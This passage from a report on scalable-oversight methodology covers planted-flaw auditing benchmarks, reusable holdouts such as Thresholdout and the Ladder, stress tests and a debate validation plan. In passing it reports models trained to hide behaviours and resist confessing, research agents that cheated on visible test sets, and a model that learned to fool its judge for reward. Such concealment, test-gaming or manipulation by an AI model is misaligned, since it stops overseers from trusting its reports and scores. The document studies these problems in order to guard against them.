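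The tools may also be somewhat overfitted to the benchmark. The researchers developed them on 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours and only the weaker training against confessing. The main results include these models, as does a featured example in which sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features, raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The researchers report results for every model, so readers could easily check whether the tools did as well on the other eight behaviours.

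In an early version, the planting also accidentally caused some models to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. This happened in 20.3% of the conversations the researchers sampled, almost always with models that had the stronger training. A tool could have used these extra replies to recognise an altered model, even if it detected nothing about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers traced the problem to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

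### The case for planting, and a fair natural test

Planted flaws allow comparisons that natural ones rarely do. Sheshadri and colleagues could give four models the same behaviour and see how the training affected an auditor's chances of success. A natural flaw usually appears in one model with one training history. Well-documented natural flaws are also scarce, and with only ten cases, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

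CriticGPT's results on natural errors show that some of what critics learn from planted bugs transfers. The evidence that auditing methods transfer is weaker because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. Models trained on narrow data for a real purpose would also contain traces of that training, so reading the traces could still be useful for checking them.

A fair natural test would use flaws that arose in ordinary work and were found without the method being tested or anything like it. Bugs found through crashes, user complaints or failed software tests would be better than bugs a reviewer noticed while reading the code. For auditing, researchers could use a model whose problem became known after release and give the auditor only what was available beforehand. That may rule out methods that need an earlier version of the model for comparison.

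The test would also need sound examples in a realistic proportion. Suppose a critic raises an alarm about 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. If half the programs are flawed, 80% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% are flawed, about 17% are correct, and the people checking them may stop paying attention. Experts who don't know which method produced a report would have to check any reported problem that isn't on the list, because it may be a real flaw that everyone else missed.

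### How much depended on the planting?

CriticGPT's developers trained it mostly on inserted bugs and used them to measure progress. One result was that it neglected errors that were rare among those bugs. It still outperformed ChatGPT on natural bugs, but by a smaller margin than on inserted ones. To find out how much of that difference came from the planting, researchers could match inserted and natural bugs by type and difficulty and compare CriticGPT's lead on each set.

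The success of reading activation differences depended much more on a quirk of the test models. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training had left a trace in the activations, and most of the agent's advantage disappeared when they made the training data more varied. Repeating that experiment while holding the strength of the planted behaviour constant would show how much of the loss came from removing the trace.

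AuditBench's tools were tuned somewhat on the benchmark, and the best one worked mainly on models trained on documents. Those models also confessed more readily than the others, so training format may not be the only reason the tool worked better on them. Comparing document-trained and conversation-trained models that confess equally often would help separate the two explanations.

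## Protecting a test set that is used repeatedly

Researchers often reuse test data, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with AuditBench, because questions with trustworthy answers are hard to produce. This is an example of adaptive data analysis, in which someone uses results on a dataset to decide what to try next on the same data.

### How scores give away answers

A test set can shape a method even if nobody trains on it. Suppose researchers score 71% on 100 questions with a debate prompt, add a line asking for shorter speeches, and keep the line because the score rises to 74%. If the gain came from three questions that happened to suit short speeches, they have adapted the prompt to them. An exact score on 100 questions can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information about the answers. Someone who changes a single answer and resubmits can learn from the new score whether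 the change was right.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only test scores. On a test made up of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. With 1,000 sets of guesses on 4,000 questions, the kept sets average only about 50.6%, but their small advantages add up. The majority vote scores about 61% on this test, though it would score 50% on new questions.

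### Fixed lists and adaptive sequences

If researchers write down all their methods before seeing any scores, ordinary statistics can allow for the number of methods. With *k* methods and *n* questions, the chance that any measured accuracy is more than *ε* away from the true one is at most

2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

For 1,001 methods and 4,000 questions, this means all the scores are within 3.6 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. But the score of the majority vote, which is the attacker's 1,001st submission, is off by about 11 points.

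The formula fails because it assumes that nobody used the test questions to choose the methods. Each set of random guesses meets this condition, but the majority vote doesn't, because a different test would have led the attacker to keep different guesses.

The formula is valid again if we count every method the researcher might have submitted after every possible sequence of replies. If each reply is an exact score on 100 questions, there are about 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten replies. If each reply is only "better" or "not better", there are 1,024. Researchers can therefore reuse a test set more times if each reply gives them less information.

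### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. Researchers can do anything they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout data only through a program that works as follows:

1. The researcher submits a method, and the program computes its average score on the training data and on the holdout data.
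2. The program compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the training score.
4. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout score with some noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

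For example, a method that scores 74% in training and 72% on the holdout will usually get the reply 74%, so the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. A method that scores 74% and 61% might get the reply 61.5%, which is the holdout score plus random noise. Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout question would barely change the probability of each reply. This property, called differential privacy, limits how closely later methods can fit the particular questions in the holdout.

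Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check individual variables. When the analyst checked them through Thresholdout instead, the classifier essentially didn't overfit to the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables did carry some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

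Every reply is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen margin of the method's true score until the budget runs out, however the researcher picks each new method. The number of methods can be enormous as long as few of them overfit the training data. However, the proof requires a very large holdout. By the proof's formulas, testing 100 methods with a budget of ten, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence would require about 55 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less demanding ones.

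An oversight protocol that involves no training could still use Thresholdout, with a development set in place of the training data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the best displayed score by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds each new score to the nearest step. With a step of 2 points, five submissions might go like this:

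| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 72% |
| 4 | 71.0% | 72% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 74% |

The second submission was better than the first, but not by enough for the researcher to find out. The researcher can't tell whether it gained one point or lost ten, so can't build on small differences that may be luck.

The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score shown, which lets it handle far more submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises its worst-case error by at most about a quarter. On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, the same increase lets the guessing attack inflate a score by roughly ten times as much, unless the score nears its maximum first.

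Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. When they used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a photo quality competition, the rankings hardly changed.

The Ladder has weaknesses that matter for oversight research. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that can cause severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Nine AI agents that share their findings might therefore need nine times as many questions as one agent if each has its own Ladder. Sharing a single Ladder would avoid this.

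### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

In practice, people have reused test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows. When Recht and colleagues retested image classifiers on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the rankings hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of a much older kind of model dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Experimenting on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, and it has probably had more tuning than ImageNet, but it showed no more sign of adaptive overfitting.

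New test sets may differ from the old ones in difficulty. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided most of this problem by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for scoring during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. The researchers found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. One exception had 400 public questions and 100 private ones, and another had 209 of each.

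Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

A more recent study, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), found similar results. It trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the two procedures tied in 48% of runs, nearly always because both led to the same settings. On a small paraphrase dataset, they tied in only 13% of runs, and the inflation slightly exceeded the normal variation for half of the models.

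Rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. That is reassuring only if all methods are tuned equally, and oversight researchers often tune their own method more than the baseline. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their settings at random, thirty at a time, so they measured selection from a fixed list, not an adaptive search.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied adaptive search in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by having Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including reward modelling, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw their validation scores but not the validation examples, and the researchers found no overfitting on any task. When they replaced the scores with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which showed only whether a model was the best so far, the agents' models did as well or slightly better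 on data the agents had never used.

The researchers think that successful strategies are simple enough to carry little information about particular test questions. To check this, they summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no validation data. The fresh agent came close to or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

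When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of the 102 models they checked did over 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data.

### Why oversight tests may be less forgiving

Bertran and colleagues' smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples. For a test of that size, with 50 submissions and seven improvements, their general formula guarantees accuracy to within 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the last. With 100 questions, those margins grow to 17 and 33 points, which are too wide to be useful. Small tests are also easier to exploit. To gain 11 points, the guessing attack needs 1,000 submissions on a 4,000-question test but only about 25 submissions on a 100-question test.

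Protection also has greater drawbacks when the test is small. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose REUSE, which tells a self-improving agent only whether its changes have been adopted. REUSE adopts a change if the new version wins often enough on the questions where it and the current version differ. It requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, to account for every sequence of decisions that might have led to the current comparison. In experiments on a forest-cover classification task, REUSE adopted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes adopted by other systems were false improvements. Its final performance was about as good as that of the best alternative.

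Those experiments used at least 2,000 evaluation examples. Suppose instead that the test set has 100 questions, two versions differ on 20 of them, and an agent proposes eight changes per round. With a 5% error rate and half of the error allowance assigned to this test, a new version would have to win 18 of the 20 in the first round. By the twentieth round, after three earlier changes, even winning all 20 would not be enough. The version of the Ladder that sets its own step size is more lenient, but its step would still be about 4.5 points, so it would hide many real improvements.

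Differences between human judges are another source of error. If judges' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average score of four judges has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, however many questions they answer. Researchers also can't reuse the same judges freely, because people remember the questions and get better at the task.

Automated search makes thousands of attempts practical. Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that so many attempts need not cause overfitting when agents receive only scores on large test sets. Wen and colleagues' agents could see the test questions and submit unlimited predictions, and they found ways to cheat. Having agents submit a model instead of predictions may therefore protect a test set better than hiding a few digits of the score.

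### Simpler measures

Most oversight teams could get much of the benefit from simpler habits.

A sealed final set is a group of questions that nobody scores until the method is finished. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data. A sealed set can be used only once, because a holdout becomes part of the search if researchers keep consulting it and revising the method, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out. The set also has to be large enough to be informative. For a method with a true accuracy of 70%, 200 sealed questions give a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 give about 3.

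A query budget limits how often anyone can score a method before the final test. The budget should cover the whole team, including its agents, but it does little to stop agents from exploiting shortcuts in the data.

Preregistration means publishing the method, the questions, the main measure and the planned analysis before collecting results. Recchia and colleagues did this for their main experiment. A rule written in advance for excluding participants would have removed any doubt about Bowman and colleagues' decision to drop two high scorers. Preregistration suits a final test better than early exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they will want to change.

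Reporting every variant tried, including failures and near-copies, lets readers estimate how much of the best variant's lead is luck. An 8-point lead is much weaker evidence of a real improvement if it belongs to the best of twenty prompts tested on 100 questions.

Fixing the random seeds in advance prevents researchers from rerunning a method until it gets a lucky score. A single fixed seed can still give a lucky score, so choosing several and reporting the average is better. Averaging over five seeds cuts the variation due to chance by more than half.

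These measures limit selection effects, but none removes a quirk that the development and test data share. In the equation from Recht and colleagues, the measures shrink the adaptivity gap and leave the distribution gap unchanged. Even if a team sealed half of the QuALITY questions, preregistered a debate protocol and tested it once, the judge would still be choosing between verified quotations from a hidden story. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between datasets are a bigger problem in machine learning than repeated testing.

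## Choosing held-out data, judges and models

If a sealed test set shares a quirk with the development data, researchers have to change something about the test to find it. The seven cases show which changes were informative. The last column of the table separates evidence that a gain depended on a quirk from evidence that tuning inflated the score.

| Case | Suspected quirk | How the method came to fit it | Most revealing test | Evidence of overfitting |
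|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with an assistant | People and model know different things | Tips from pilot runs, answers shown to participants | Questions people knew little about | Weak, because much else changed too |
| Debate about hidden passages | Judge can rely on verified quotations | Years of revised formats on one dataset | Tasks with nothing hidden | Moderate for the quirk, weak for tuning |
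| One judge for everything | That judge's own weaknesses | Judge supplied the rewards | A second judge | Moderate for consultants, weak for debaters |
| Weak-to-strong training | Students are bad at copying their teachers | True labels guided the choice of method for each setting | Teacher's answer added to the prompt | Strong for the quirk, weak for tuning |
| Truth without labels | No feature more prominent than truth | Little tuning, but convenient datasets | A professor's opinion added to the prompt | Strong for the quirk, weak for tuning |
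| Automated researchers | Patterns in the answers and in who wrote them | Unlimited scoring on the test set | Inspecting the entries, then new tasks | Strong for disqualified entries, unclear for the best method |
| Planted flaws | Traces left by planting | Critics trained mostly on inserted bugs | Natural bugs, more varied training data | Strong for reading activations, moderate for CriticGPT |

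The cases differ most in whether anyone can explain what went wrong. The automated researchers' maths shortcut was to pick the most common answer, and it is easy to see why this scores well and to predict where it will fail.

In other cases, researchers changed one feature and kept the models and questions the same. They added a professor's opinion or the teacher's answer to the prompt, or reanalyzed old transcripts without the consultants who had argued against the model's own answer. These tests show that a result depended on the feature, even when the reason is uncertain.

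Some failures remain unexplained. The best automated method recovered half as much of the gap on coding as on chat, and the confidence loss did worse on Amazon reviews than plain training did. These may be cases of overfitting, but nobody has identified a quirk and removed it. A developer who knows the shortcut can check whether a new task contains it, whereas after an unexplained failure the developer knows only one place where the method doesn't work.

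### What to hold out

| Held out | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same dataset | A version that won by luck | Any quirk of the whole dataset |
| Other datasets for the same task | Habits of one dataset's authors | Quirks the datasets share, such as equal numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Domains | Reliance on one subject or kind of evidence | Which of the many differences caused a failure |
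| Model pairs and sizes | Reliance on one family or one gap in ability | Problems that only stronger models will cause |
| Judges | Tactics that work on one judge | Mistakes that all the judges make |
| Participants | Instructions that suited one small group | Quirks of the questions or the models |
| Source of the asymmetry | Reliance on hidden text or another artificial handicap | Weaknesses common to every handicap tried |

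Holding out questions is the easiest of these checks, but it can be badly misleading. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward rose on held-out problems as well as training problems, even as its accuracy fell. The gap between training and validation rewards was even smaller than when an answer key supplied the reward. The model had learned to fool the judge in a way that worked just as well on new questions, so a team that looked only at the reward would have seen excellent generalisation.

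A single new judge may not be enough either. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several model judges with no beliefs planted in their prompts. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two teams that each tested only one of these judges would have reached opposite conclusions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol that beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The main judges were two weak models, and the study adds GPT-4 as a stronger judge to see how much the comparison depends on the judge's ability.

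Researchers can also vary what makes the judge weaker than the debaters. They can hide a text from the judge, use a smaller model, limit how long the judge may reason, or withhold a tool, as Sudhir and colleagues did with a calculator. If a protocol helps under only one of these handicaps, its gain is probably due more to that handicap than to a general improvement in oversight.

The handicap can affect the supervised model too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, whose starting model had nearly mastered its maths dataset. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The two teams reached quite different conclusions about training with debate, though the restriction may not be the reason,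 because their models and data also differed.

### What changed and what stayed the same

"Out-of-distribution" means only that the test examples differ in some way from the development examples, though researchers often report such results as if the term described a level of difficulty. The automated researchers' maths shortcut passed an out-of-distribution test because the pattern it relied on stayed the same in the test examples.

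A useful report lists which features changed and which stayed the same. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, a person might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. The specific claim changed but the broad topic stayed the same, and the researchers had told the debaters to keep their arguments consistent with one general position on that topic. This tests whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions, but it can't show whether debate would work in a new field.

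Listing the features also makes a success easier to interpret. If a debate method keeps its gain when the subject changes from programming to law, the subject probably wasn't essential. But if both tests had two options and a fixed share of wrong answers, the method might still depend on either of those features.

### Stress tests and underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain how models with equal test scores can behave differently in other settings. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Scores on that data can't distinguish these models, so which one training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

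One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of roughly *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not *β* and *D* separately. The rate is 0.25 if *β* is 0.5 and *D* is 4, but also if *β* is 0.3 and *D* is 20. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair and 53% with the second.

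The same thing happens with large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

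D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong feature. The automated researchers' maths data had a structural problem, because counting answers was a good way to score. Retraining with a new seed won't fix that, but changing the data might. The CCS probes look more like underspecification, since they were all trained on the same data but only about half of them learned Alice's opinions about companies.

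A team that trains debaters should train several with different seeds and report the stress-test result for each, because an average could hide one debater that learned to mislead the judge.

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test, and each has a use in oversight research:

- A stratified test splits existing results by some feature. For example, researchers can report a judge's accuracy separately for cases where the stronger model was right and where it was wrong. This needs no new data, but some of the groups may be small.
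- A shifted test uses a new set of examples that differs in a chosen way, such as solutions by a different model.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an example and compares the two verdicts, as in the experiment with the professor.

D'Amour and colleagues found that success on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of success on another. They therefore recommend building tests around what an application requires rather than relying on a standard collection.

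### Removing or reversing a quirk

Researchers start with a specific suspicion about an oversight method, such as that its gain comes from verified quotations. They then remove or reverse the suspected feature, keep everything else as similar as they can, and measure the method's lead over its baseline again.

Suppose a shortcut points to the right answer on 80% of two-option questions. Researchers can remove it by making it point to either answer at random, or reverse it so that it points to the right answer 20% of the time.

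| Method | Original test | Shortcut removed | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Follows it on half of the questions | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Never uses it | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All three methods look the same on the original test. (The table assumes that they are right 80% of the time when they don't use the shortcut.) Reversal doubles the drop in accuracy, so researchers need only about a quarter as many questions to detect it. But reversal can also lower a judge's score for giving sensible weight to something like a professor's opinion, so it's best suited to features that should carry no weight, such as the style of the model that wrote a solution.

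A method's lead can shrink under a new judge even when the method still works. Elasky and colleagues took a set of debates and consultancies about programming problems and replaced the judge with a larger model from the same family. The larger judge needed less help, so consultancy's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while debate's barely moved, from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's lead therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Researchers should publish both scores as well as the difference.

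### Controls for simpler explanations

A method's gain may also come from something much simpler than the protocol. One control for this is OpenTrust, in which the judge always accepts the stronger model's answer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about hidden text and 71% of those with images. A judge who scores lower than this on the same type of question after a debate would have done better to accept the model's answer. Because OpenTrust catches none of the model's mistakes, researchers should also report how many the judge catches.

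Another control gives the judge the protocol's inputs but leaves out the interaction. Elasky and colleagues showed judges the proposed solution and the critic's opening assessment but no later speeches. For the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, judges reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99% of the time, so a single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain.

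Sudhir and colleagues made a similar comparison between consultancy and a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument and can't ask questions. Judges who could question the consultant did worse on the agent score difference. The questioning was supposed to protect the judge, but it seems to have made manipulation easier.

Debate also uses more computation than a single consultancy, and extra computation can improve results by itself. Elasky and colleagues tested for this effect on programming problems by adding a second, independent consultant. Consultancy's score rose by an insignificant 2.1 points for one pair of models and fell by 5.6 for another. Other teams should still include this control, because two consultants came close to matching debate in the New York University study.

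Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment without using ground-truth labels to choose any setting, including the stopping point, the prompt, any threshold for a "yes" and any rule for excluding participants. The difference between this result and the best result with labels shows how much the labels contributed. Researchers can spot some problems without labels, such as the ever-longer critiques that won almost every time in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' early runs.

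### A validation plan for a debate variant

Suppose a team has developed a variant in which the critic must list up to three claims about a solution, and the judge must check each claim before giving a verdict. In development, judges were right 8 points more often than with the stronger of two baselines, open consultancy and a single critique. The team wants to claim that the variant helps a weaker judge assess technical work when nothing is hidden. It could write down the following plan before the final tests:

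1. Development. The team uses programming problems and logic puzzles, with a small model from family A as the judge. It may look at the labels as often as it likes and records every version it tries.
2. Sealed domain. An outside group collects 1,000 short statistical analyses, half of them with mistakes that arose in ordinary work. The subject and the kind of evidence change. The judge can still see everything, and the share of flawed cases stays the same.
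3. Unused judge family. A model from family B, about as capable as the first judge, reads the same debates.
4. Human judges. The team recruits 160 people who know some statistics and took no part in piloting. Half of them use the variant and half use the stronger baseline, with ten cases each.
5. Larger debater. A more capable model takes over as both proposer and critic, while the original judge stays.
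6. Permitted retuning. The team may adapt its instructions to the new format after reading 20 extra analyses without labels. It may not change anything after seeing a score, and it also reports the result with the original instructions.
7. Failure. The variant fails on the sealed domain if the 95% confidence interval for its lead lies entirely below 4 points, half of the lead in development. It succeeds if the lead is at least 4 points and the interval excludes zero. Any other result is inconclusive.

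The team should run most of these changes one at a time, then run a final test with all of them together. If the lead holds with the family B judge but disappears with human judges, the two model judges may share a weakness or be better than people at checking claims. Reading the claims that people accepted by mistake would help decide which.

Results with the larger debater need a different standard. Its solutions may be harder to judge, so the lead could change for several reasons. But if judges become less accurate as debaters become more capable, that is a bad sign for scalable oversight. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters raised judges' accuracy slightly, mainly on tasks with hidden text, so the team should not expect a large improvement when nothing is hidden.

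### Cost and statistical power

The size of the sealed set decides whether the failure rule means anything. When the same judge considers the same cases under two protocols, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√((*d* − *g*²) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *g* is the difference in accuracy, and *d* is the share of cases where the judge is right under one protocol and wrong under the other. If *d* is 20%, 1,000 cases give a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the variant's lead has completely disappeared, the plan has about an 80% chance of declaring failure. With 128 cases, the number Kenton and colleagues sampled for each task, that chance falls to about 17%. (They combined several tasks for their main comparisons.)

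A team using human judges needs to calculate separately how many to recruit. Suppose people are right 62% of the time with the baseline and 70% with the variant. If each person judges one case, the team needs about 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judges ten cases and the correlation between verdicts by the same person is 0.05, about 80 people in each group are enough. But people who judge several cases can learn from earlier ones, which is why Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate.

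When groups are small, finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence that a benefit transfers. In Carro and colleagues' study, people scored 57.6% when the final question matched the debate and 58.4% when it concerned a related subject. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But judging from the percentages, each group had only about 90 people, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. The score on related subjects was also not significantly better than guessing.

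Elasky and colleagues handle their null results more carefully. They calculate that they could reliably have detected gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points for the two pairs of models that didn't benefit, so they rule out a large gain without claiming that there was none.

The tests vary widely in cost. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million model calls to cover nine tasks and several protocols. Testing a new model judge on saved transcripts is much cheaper, because nobody has to generate the debates again. Expert labels may be the largest expense. If a statistician needs half an hour for each analysis, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours. A team that can't afford this could seal a smaller set and state in advance that the test can detect only a large loss.

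Requiring success on every test would also be a mistake. If a good method has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Researchers should instead state which part of the claim each test settles. For example, if a variant fails with human judges, that would rule out the claim that it helps people, but it might still be useful for training with a model judge.

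### Methods for a known domain

A debate protocol for checking code could be valuable even if it fails on contract law, and requiring methods to work in every domain would rule it out. Relying on a quirk of the experiment is also harmless if the quirk will reliably be present when the method is used.

This argument applies to one of D'Amour and colleagues' medical examples, a set of models that use hospital records to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. All 15 versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their scores fell and varied more when the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests unrelated to diagnosing the injury. The models had learned patterns in when and why doctors order tests. These patterns could help in a hospital whose routines stay the same, but cause errors if the schedule changes or the model is used in another hospital.

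The right test therefore depends on the claim. If the team behind the debate variant wanted to use it only for programming, the team could test it on recent code from the projects it would supervise instead of statistical analyses. The team would still need to test new judges and debaters, because it will probably replace those models long before it stops reviewing code. If the team planned to use the variant on programs too complex for its own experts to check, success on ordinary code reviews would not be enough, even though both tasks involve programming.
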